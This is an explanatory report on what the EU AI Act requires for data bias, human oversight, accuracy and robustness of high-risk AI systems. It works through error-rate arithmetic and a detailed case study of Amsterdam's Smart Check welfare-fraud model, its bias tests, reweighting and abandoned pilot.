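# Testing for bias and robustness and designing human oversight for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

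## What Articles 10, 14 and 15 require, of whom and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the harm their use could do. It bans a few practices and places few requirements on most systems. Its heaviest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, whose use can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

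Article 10 covers the data used to develop a high-risk AI system, including bias in that data. Article 14 covers human oversight by people who monitor the system in use and can overrule it. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness (whether performance holds up when inputs are faulty or conditions change) and cybersecurity. As in European product-safety law, legislators state the goals in general terms and leave the measurements to technical standards. Most of those standards are unfinished for AI, so anyone who wants to know what "appropriate" accuracy means has to start from the wording of the articles.

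### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must also pass a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

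Under either route, whether a system is high-risk depends almost entirely on its intended purpose rather than its technology. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it is built on a language model that would not be high-risk when used to draft advertisements. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, in sales materials as well as manuals, so a brochure that promises to "find your best candidates" is evidence of what the system is for.

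Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement before the system goes on the market. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, which in EU data protection law means evaluating personal aspects of someone by automated means. A tool that scores applicants on their likely performance will generally profile them.

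Among the products covered by Annex I, Articles 10, 14 and 15 apply directly only to those in Section A, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, matching requirements must come through each sector's own legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also lets the Commission limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for Section A products where the sector's law already protects people at least as well.

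### Provider and deployer

The Act divides duties between two main parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority. If a software firm sells a CV ranker to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

Articles 10, 14 and 15 bind the provider, through Article 16. The provider also needs a quality management system and has to correct, withdraw or recall a system that fails the requirements. The deployer's list, in Article 26, is shorter and concerns use. The marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's working copy, includes these duties for the supermarket chain:

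- follow the instructions for use, the document in which the provider sets out the system's purpose, limits and oversight measures;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them;
- make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that the chain controls them;
- monitor the system, suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents;
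- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace.

That list does not include testing for bias. Article 4a allows both providers and deployers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for bias, but it expressly creates no duty for deployers to look for it. So the provider must examine for bias even though it may never see the supermarket's applicants, while the deployer, which does see them, only has to monitor.

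Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants has probably done the last of these, and would then have to meet the requirements of Articles 10, 14 and 15 itself.

### Article 10: data and bias

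Article 10 distinguishes three kinds of data set. Developers use training data to fit the model's parameters, validation data to tune the model and its learning process, and testing data for an independent check of performance before release. All three need data governance suited to the system's intended purpose, and Article 10(2) lists what that governance must cover.

Point (f) requires an examination for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, especially where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This can happen with a CV ranker when the firm hires the people it ranks highest and their records become next year's examples of successful applicants, which reinforces any early skew. Point (g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" any biases found. Point (h)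 requires the provider to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, such as having hardly any applicants over 55 in the training data, and to work out how to address them.

Article 10(3) requires the provider to use data sets that are relevant to the intended purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Several data sets together may meet these requirements even if none does alone. Under Article 10(4), the data must also take into account the setting in which the system will be used, to the extent the intended purpose requires it. For example, a developer who trains a ranker on French applications and sells it in Finland may have to account for differences between the two countries.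 For a system that involves no model training, such as a set of hand-written rules, Article 10(6) applies these requirements only to the testing data.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of those adjectives. It does not specify how many people from each group a data set needs to be "sufficiently representative", or even which groups count. It defines "performance" as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose, but it does not define bias.

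A second gap is that Article 10 is about data sets, but a model can treat groups unequally for reasons that inspecting the data won't reveal, such as the choice of what it should predict or where the developer sets the cut-off. The duty to examine the system's outputs has to come mostly from Articles 9 and 13. Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to fundamental rights and test the system. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

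### Article 14: human oversight

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The risks covered include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider who knows that busy recruiters will read only the top ten names has to account for that in the design.

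Article 14(3) requires human oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds some measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows why an application scored low. It specifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of every rejected application. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff to carry them out.

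Article 14(4) sets out what the overseers must be in a position to do. They need to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it misbehaves, and to interpret its output correctly. They must be able to set the output aside in any particular case, by overriding it, reversing it or not using the system at all. They need a way to interrupt the system, by a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. And they must "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. (Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition.)

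The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no figure for how many cases one person may oversee, how long a review should take, or how often a competent reviewer ought to disagree with the system. The clause on automation bias requires especially little, since a recruiter can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. A company whose staff may override the ranker but never do could argue that it satisfies the list. A regulator who disagreed would have to rely on the word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph and on evidence of what the staff did.

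### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15(1) requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle, so good laboratory results are not enough if performance declines in use. Article 15(2) leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to be developed later and requires the Commission to encourage that work. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the accuracy level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 extends the declaration to robustness and cybersecurity, and to any foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected level of any of the three.

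Article 15(4) requires systems to be robust, meaning "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Permitted means include backup and fail-safe plans. A system that keeps learning after release needs safeguards against feedback loops, which Article 10(2)(f) also addresses for data.

Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks. It names the corruption of training data (data poisoning) and of ready-made model components (model poisoning), and inputs altered to make the model err (adversarial examples). It also names attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Under the 2026 amendment, a system within the scope of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it fulfils the conditions in that law.

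### Counting errors

"Accuracy" has an everyday meaning, the share of answers that are right, and it is a poor guide on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system screens 1,000 patients for a disease and doctors later establish who had it. The results fit in a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 80 | 135 | 215 |
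| System does not flag | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Each of the standard rates is one cell or total over another:

- Base rate, how common the disease is: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- False positive rate, the share of healthy people whom the system flags: 135 / 900 = 15%.
- False negative rate, the share of ill people whom it misses: 20 / 100 = 20%.
- Precision, the share of flagged people who are ill: 80 / 215 = 37%.

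The system gives the right answer for 80 + 765 = 845 people, an accuracy of 84.5%. A system that flagged nobody would be useless, yet its accuracy would be 90%. This is why Article 15(3) has to cover the accuracy metric as well as the level.

Precision also moves when the error rates stay still. Write b for the base rate, FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then:

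precision = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR]

With the figures above, precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.135), or 37%. At a hospital where only 2% of patients have the disease, the same system with the same error rates has a precision of just under 10%. About nine in ten flags are then false alarms, although the provider's declared error rates remain true.

The same arithmetic complicates bias testing. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients are in group A, where 60 are ill, and the other 200 are in group B, where 40 are ill. Suppose also that the error rates are the same in both groups.

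| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60 / 800 = 7.5% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 111 / 740 = 15% | 24 / 160 = 15% |
| False negative rate | 12 / 60 = 20% | 8 / 40 = 20% |
| Precision | 48 / 159 = 30% | 32 / 56 = 57% |

The system treats the groups alike in that a healthy person runs the same risk of a false alarm in either, but a flag is almost twice as likely to be right in group B. The formula shows that when base rates differ, any model with equal error rates has unequal precision, unless it makes no false positives or finds nobody who is ill. The provider has to choose which equality matters for the particular use, and Article 10 contains no guidance on that choice.

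Totals can also hide differences that only a breakdown by group would show. If the 135 false positives were instead divided into 75 in group A and 60 in group B, the overall false positive rate would still be 15%, but the rate would be about 10% in group A and 37.5% in group B.

A data set can match the population exactly and still have too few people for a breakdown by group to detect a serious difference, which matters when judging whether it is "sufficiently representative". Group B makes up a fifth of the sample, and if it also makes up a fifth of the hospital's patients, the sample reflects its share correctly. But the group's false negative rate of 20% is based on only 40 ill people, of whom the system missed eight. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) for that rate runs from roughly 10% to 35%.

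### Who picks the number

The Act sets no pass mark for any of these rates, but it requires the provider to set one. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The provider therefore chooses which rates to measure and which values are acceptable before seeing the results. Article 8 ties compliance to the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which gives an authority some ground for calling a threshold too lax.

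There is a reasonable case for letting providers set their own thresholds. Missing a tumour and missing a job applicant are different harms, and a single legal maximum for false negatives would be arbitrary for both and soon out of date. But a provider that sets its own threshold will tend to choose one its system can pass. Standards were supposed to supply an external benchmark, and without one an auditor can check little more than whether the provider followed its own rule.

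### Application dates

They were also supposed to be ready sooner. The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with those for Annex I products following a year later. The European Union's amending regulation, which dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, moved both dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as CV-sorting software;
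- 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, such as the AI in a surgical robot.

According to Recital 40, the regulation postponed the date because standards, alternative guidance and the national authorities that are to supervise the rules were all behind schedule, and keeping the old date risked significantly raising compliance costs. The new dates are fixed and apply even if the standards are not ready.

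Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before its application date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, having one unit on the market before that date is enough for this treatment to cover the whole type and model. A vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of a CV ranker in November 2027 may therefore go on selling identical copies to private employers without meeting Articles 10, 14 or 15. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

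### Standards and guidelines

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests from the official standards bodies, here CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standard. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. The European Commission explains that this leaves the authorities with the burden of disproving compliance.

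One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has been published and cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The citation followed on 14 October 2026, according to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers how a provider organises and documents its work, the subject of Article 17, and does not settle whether a 20% false negative rate is acceptable.

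The standards that bear on Articles 10, 14 and 15 are further back:

| Standard | Subject | Article | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Draft text out in November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data sets | 10 | Under development since September 2024 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |
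| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Public enquiry from May to July 2026 |

The bias draft could close the gap between data and outputs. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute, the draft covers bias from algorithm design as well as from data. It also covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification", an odd phrase because the law prohibits some discrimination whatever they specify. The data set draft is meant to provide metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. These criteria closely follow the wording of Article 10(3). Work on that draft began in September 2024, according to DIN's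 *Artificial Intelligence*.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July, includes the draft standard on human oversight among the unfinished work. The cybersecurity draft is further along, with a public enquiry that ran until 14 July, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). After an enquiry, a draft still has to go through a formal vote and then the Commission's review.

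The standards on accuracy and robustness are the main concern. DIN's two *AI trustworthiness framework* project pages, one on accuracy and one on robustness, give 4 August 2026 as the start date and list no draft. The bias standard took two years from its start to a published draft. At that pace, drafts on accuracy and robustness would appear in August 2028, eight months after the rules begin to apply to Annex III systems. This is a rough estimate, since some drafting may have been done earlier, but there is little time to spare.

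A provider must comply even when it has no standard to follow, and Article 17 requires its quality management system to record how else it will meet the requirements. International standards can help. Portail Qualité lists published standards on unwanted bias in machine learning and on the robustness of neural networks. Following them gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites a European version.

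Official guidelines are the other source of detail. The Commission had to publish guidance on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026 but missed the deadline, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported. On 19 May it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which include worked examples, and consulted on them. The draft helps providers decide whether Articles 10, 14 and 15 apply to their systems. Under Article 96, the Commission must also write separate guidelines on what Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 require, but it has no deadline for them.

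## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: testing data and outputs for bias

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected what it found, and tried the corrected version on real applicants. It then found bias in the opposite direction and abandoned the project. Few public bodies have tested a model so thoroughly and let outsiders see the results, so the case is useful for learning how the examination for bias in Article 10 works and what it can miss.

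Most of the detail comes from an investigation that the newsroom Lighthouse Reports published in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

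The AI Act did not yet exist when the pilot ran. Smart Check would very probably be high-risk under the Act, since Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for public benefits. The city built the model in house, so it would have been both provider and deployer.

### What the model did

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every application for benefits and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, gave the reporters. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and more of their investigations would be justified.

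The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who first checked whether it deserved a closer look. Another employee made the final decision on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms.

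The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. This is sensible, but it is weak evidence that the model is unbiased, because features that seem unrelated to these traits can still reveal them in combination. One way to check is to train a second model to predict nationality from the 15 features. If its predictions are much better than chance, the features contain information about nationality, and the first model can use that information too.

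*The Fairness Handbook* (2022) by the City of Amsterdam describes its method for this, the feature review. For each feature, developers and domain experts write down where it comes from, why it should predict the outcome and which protected characteristics it may be linked to. Either check requires data on the protected characteristic, which the model must not use. Amsterdam had nationality on file, but data on ethnic origin is harder to get, as the Dutch student grant checks will show.

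### Testing the data

The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The model learned which features were associated with that label.

Representation is the easiest thing to test because it only requires counting. The developer tabulates the files by group and by label, then compares the shares with those among current applicants. The counts shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. Suppose, with invented proportions, that a fifth of the 3,400 files concerned people with a non-Western nationality, that half of those people were women and that a third of the women had children. That leaves 113 files. If half of them were labelled investigation-worthy, the model had only about 57 such examples from that group to learn from.

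Label quality is harder to check, because a bias test that treats the labels as correct cannot detect errors in them. Each label records an investigator's conclusion, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the model would learn to do the same, and a later bias test would count the resulting flags as correct.

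The developer therefore has to check the labels directly. Two investigators can label the same old files separately, with names and nationalities hidden. Some agreement will be luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 80 of 100 files and each calls half the files worthy, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A clearly lower kappa for one group would mean its labels are less reliable. Comparing the new labels with the original ones also shows whether investigators were harsher when they could see nationality.

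The developer should also count missing values by group. Suppose the assets field is empty for 2% of Dutch applicants and 12% of others, and the software fills the gaps with zero. The model then treats unknown assets as no assets six times as often for non-Dutch applicants. The developer can refit the model with a different rule for filling gaps and see which applicants' flags change.

The most serious problem with Smart Check's data was that it contained outcomes only for people who had been investigated. Caseworkers flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries, Lighthouse Reports found, but more than half of the training files were labelled "investigation-worthy".

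This distorts the scores. Suppose, for illustration, that exactly half of the training files were investigation-worthy, that 7% of all applications are, and that the two populations are otherwise alike, though they surely weren't. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07 / 0.93 converts this to odds of 0.096 in the real population, or a probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance of being investigation-worthy.

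Selection can also give a model the opposite bias to the caseworkers'. The city's test of its caseworkers found that they wrongly investigated Dutch nationals more often than others, and women more often than men. People wrongly investigated enter the training data as examples of low risk. If caseworkers needed less suspicion to investigate a Dutch applicant, more of the Dutch files would be low-risk examples, and the model would learn to give similar applicants lower risk scores. That would fit the first bias test, in which the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants and men, although nobody has shown that it was the cause.

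A random sample of applications, investigated regardless of their score, would give a much better picture. But it would subject people to scrutiny without any grounds for suspicion. The sample would also have to be fairly large, because if 7% of applications are worth investigating, 500 random files will contain only about 35 of them.

### Testing the outputs

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged to find out which flags were wrong. This had no consequences for the applicants.

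The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, however. Lighthouse Reports published enough figures on the original model to compare them. The last two rows here follow from the others by arithmetic:

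| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Investigation-worthy (base rate) | 47% | 60% |
| Share of worthy cases caught (true positive rate) | 44% | 59% |

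The *selection rate ratio* compares how often the model flags each group, regardless of whether the flags are correct. Here it is 34.6 / 53.0 = 0.65. Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination, but the city's handbook advises developers to set a threshold that suits the case.

The rule is awkward to apply to a burden such as an investigation, because the ratio can compare either the shares of people flagged or the shares not flagged. Smart Check's ratio for people not flagged is 0.72, so it fails the rule on both measures. But a model that flags 4% of one group and 2% of another has a ratio of 0.5 for people flagged and 0.98 for people not flagged. A report that doesn't say which ratio it uses could hide a twofold difference in how often the groups are flagged.

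Smart Check was also far from *equal false positive rates*, with 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

On *equal precision*, by contrast, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, since 40% of their flags were wrong against 33% for the others.

The city chose a fourth measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly and considered precision too narrowly focused on efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, since it requires knowing only which flags were wrong and how many people are in each group, not how many cases the model missed.

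But equal false positive shares do not guarantee equal false positive rates. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the fraction of the group with nothing to investigate. With the base rates in the table, a share of 15% for both groups would mean a false positive rate of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. A model could therefore pass the city's test while blameless non-Dutch applicants remained more likely to be investigated than blameless Dutch ones.

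The handbook also includes a decision tree for choosing a measure, taken from the University of Chicago's Aequitas toolkit. One of its questions is whether the developer trusts the labels. Developers who answer "no" should test whether the decision would change if the same person belonged to another group, an approach called counterfactual fairness, instead of comparing error rates. (Paired tests, covered in the section on CV screening, use a similar idea.) Given what the city had admitted about its labels, it is hard to see how it could have confidently answered "yes".

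### Why the measures conflict

The precision formula in the previous section can be rearranged to show why no choice of measure would have satisfied everyone. Let p be the base rate, PPV the precision (short for positive predictive value), TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. In any group, correct flags make up p × TPR of the total and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, by the definition of precision. Setting the two equal gives:

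FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.2 and 0.4, and a model has a precision of 0.5 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in both. In the first group, the model flags 120 of the 200 cases worth investigating. Because half its flags are wrong, it also flags 120 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 0.15. In the second group, it correctly flags 240 of 400 and wrongly flags 240 of 600, a false positive rate of 0.40. A blameless person in the second group is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though the model's precision and true positive rate are the same in both groups.

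The developer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. Lowering the second group's rate to 0.15 while keeping precision at 0.5 would mean catching only 22.5% of the investigation-worthy cases in that group.

The formula generally rules out perfect equality on all three rates, but it still allows a developer to replace a poor model with a better one that has smaller gaps on every measure. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the point when it says that reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another.

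With the precision and true positive rate for Dutch applicants and the base rate for non-Dutch applicants, the formula gives a false positive rate of 43%, close to the 44% observed for non-Dutch applicants. The difference in base rates alone would therefore produce a gap between the groups about as large as the one observed. This is a weak defence of the model, because the base rates depend on subjective labels and, at 47% and 60%, are far above the 7% of beneficiaries whom caseworkers flagged.

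### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the project would end if it could not correct the bias, so it reweighted the training data, changing how much each file counts when the model learns. A file's weight is usually the number of files that would share its group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the number that actually do.

Suppose there are 1,000 files, 600 of them on people with a Western nationality, and that 510 files, or 51%, are investigation-worthy. If nationality and label were unrelated, 51% of the 600 Western files would be worthy, which is 306. All the numbers here are invented:

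| | Files | Weight | Weighted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 270 | 306 / 270 = 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, not worthy | 330 | 294 / 330 = 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 240 | 204 / 240 = 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 196 / 160 = 1.23 | 196 |

Before weighting, 45% of Western files and 60% of non-Western files were labelled worthy of investigation. After weighting, the share was 51% in both groups, so the model gained little from features that only indicate nationality. The city's weights moved in the same directions.

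After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center article. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," said Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot.

The city had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. The gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse after the change. The city had not checked for bias against parents, as a spokesperson confirmed after the article appeared, so it could not have known that its correction harmed them.

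Reweighting equalises the labels across groups in the training data, but the model's error rates may still differ between groups in use. If part of the original difference between the groups was real, the model also learns a false pattern from the weighted data. Only testing the model again on new applicants can show whether its error rates are equal.

### The pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but according to the city's own pages, it started in April.

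The bias returned, mostly in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the share that found something was almost the same as when caseworkers chose whom to investigate.

The city's account is more favourable. According to the City of Amsterdam's project page, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are difficult to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no current figures to compare it with, although the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications. Without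 a proper comparison group, a claim that the model outperformed the caseworkers deserves some scepticism.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because the city had set the threshold for a population with far more cases worth investigating. Raising the threshold would have helped. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The weights may have overcorrected when the model was used on ordinary applicants, or the applicants may have differed from those of the year before. Part of the reversal may also have been chance.

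### How small groups limit a bias test

Suppose a model flags 30 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. The flag rates differ by 10 points, but another 200 people from the same groups would give a somewhat different result. For rates r₁ and r₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the approximate 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂]

With 100 people in each group, the margin is about 12 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 22. Quadrupling the groups to 400 people each only halves the margin to about 6 points, which gives a range of 4 to 16.

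The margins are even wider for error rates, because each rate is calculated from only part of a group. For example, the false negative rate in the previous section was based on 40 ill patients.

Even the overall numbers in the pilot were small. Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% difference between women and men without a margin of error, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the model wrongly flagged each group. Suppose there were 800 women and 800 men. If the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a margin of error of 3 points. That would be weak evidence, because the difference could easily be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 24.4% of the women and 20% of the men, the difference of 4.4 points would just exceed its margin of 4.1 and would be moderate evidence.

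Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false positive. Lighthouse Reports compared results for eight demographic characteristics. If the model were unbiased and the eight tests were independent, at least one test would still have a 34% chance of showing a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The real figure is lower because the tests overlap (three of them are age limits), but a developer should still decide beforehand which comparisons matter most.

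The opposite mistake is probably more common in compliance work. A provider tests a group of 60 people, finds no significant difference and reports no bias. A test on so few people would miss all but a very large difference, so the report should give the margin of error or the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected.

### Why the city stopped

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but they accepted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council that he was ending the pilot. According to the City of Amsterdam, he stopped it because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. Council members agreed in April 2024.

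No test could have met that condition, since every estimate has a margin of error. A workable condition would have set, before the pilot, the largest difference the city would tolerate and how sure it needed to be that the true difference was smaller. Article 9(8) now requires such thresholds to be set in advance. In its handbook, the city left the thresholds to each project and its stakeholders, noting that there was no widely accepted way to set them.

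Stopping also meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. Still, the caseworkers' bias doesn't justify a new system that costs money and, by the journalists' account, finds no more problems than they do.

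### The objection from welfare recipients

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other residents, objected to the city's plan before the first bias test. It heard the plan in late 2021 and, after two more meetings, wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

According to the City of Amsterdam's summary, the council complained that treating a trait such as year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory. It also said that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, and put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3%. Its third complaint was that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

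The city went ahead, but it removed age and other variables that could introduce bias and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. In the Algorithm Register, it argued that the model was proportionate because greater accuracy would spare people unnecessary investigations. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefit system.

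That reply understates the objection. The city's case for proportionality depended on the model leading to fewer people being investigated, but in the pilot it led to more. As for democratic control, city council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected on more technical grounds. He argued that reweighting by nationality might make the model fair to migrants overall but leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The sample sizes support his argument, because each further division makes the groups smaller, and a developer soon reaches combinations too small to test usefully. De Zwart concluded that the city should not use the system. One could also conclude that the city should test the combinations where harm is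 most likely and admit that the rest are unknown. But neither reweighting nor selective testing would resolve the Participation Council's complaint, which was partly that its members did not want an algorithm to profile them, even if its errors were spread evenly across groups.

### What the tests leave for an auditor

Amsterdam's handbook and the project itself provide a reasonable list of records:

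- a datasheet on where the training data came from, the period it covers and how staff processed it;
- the feature review, with the suspected proxies;
- the bias analysis, with the chosen measure, the reasons for choosing it and the results by group;
- a model card, a one- or two-page summary of performance by group and known weaknesses;
- the assessments of effects on data protection and human rights;
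- a monitoring plan that names who handles complaints and logs errors after release.

The bias analysis should contain the confusion matrix for each group, in raw counts, because an auditor can calculate all these measures from it. Naming the measures is not enough, because the handbook itself gives the formula for precision under "equalized odds" and the formula for the selection rate under "Positive Predictive Value".

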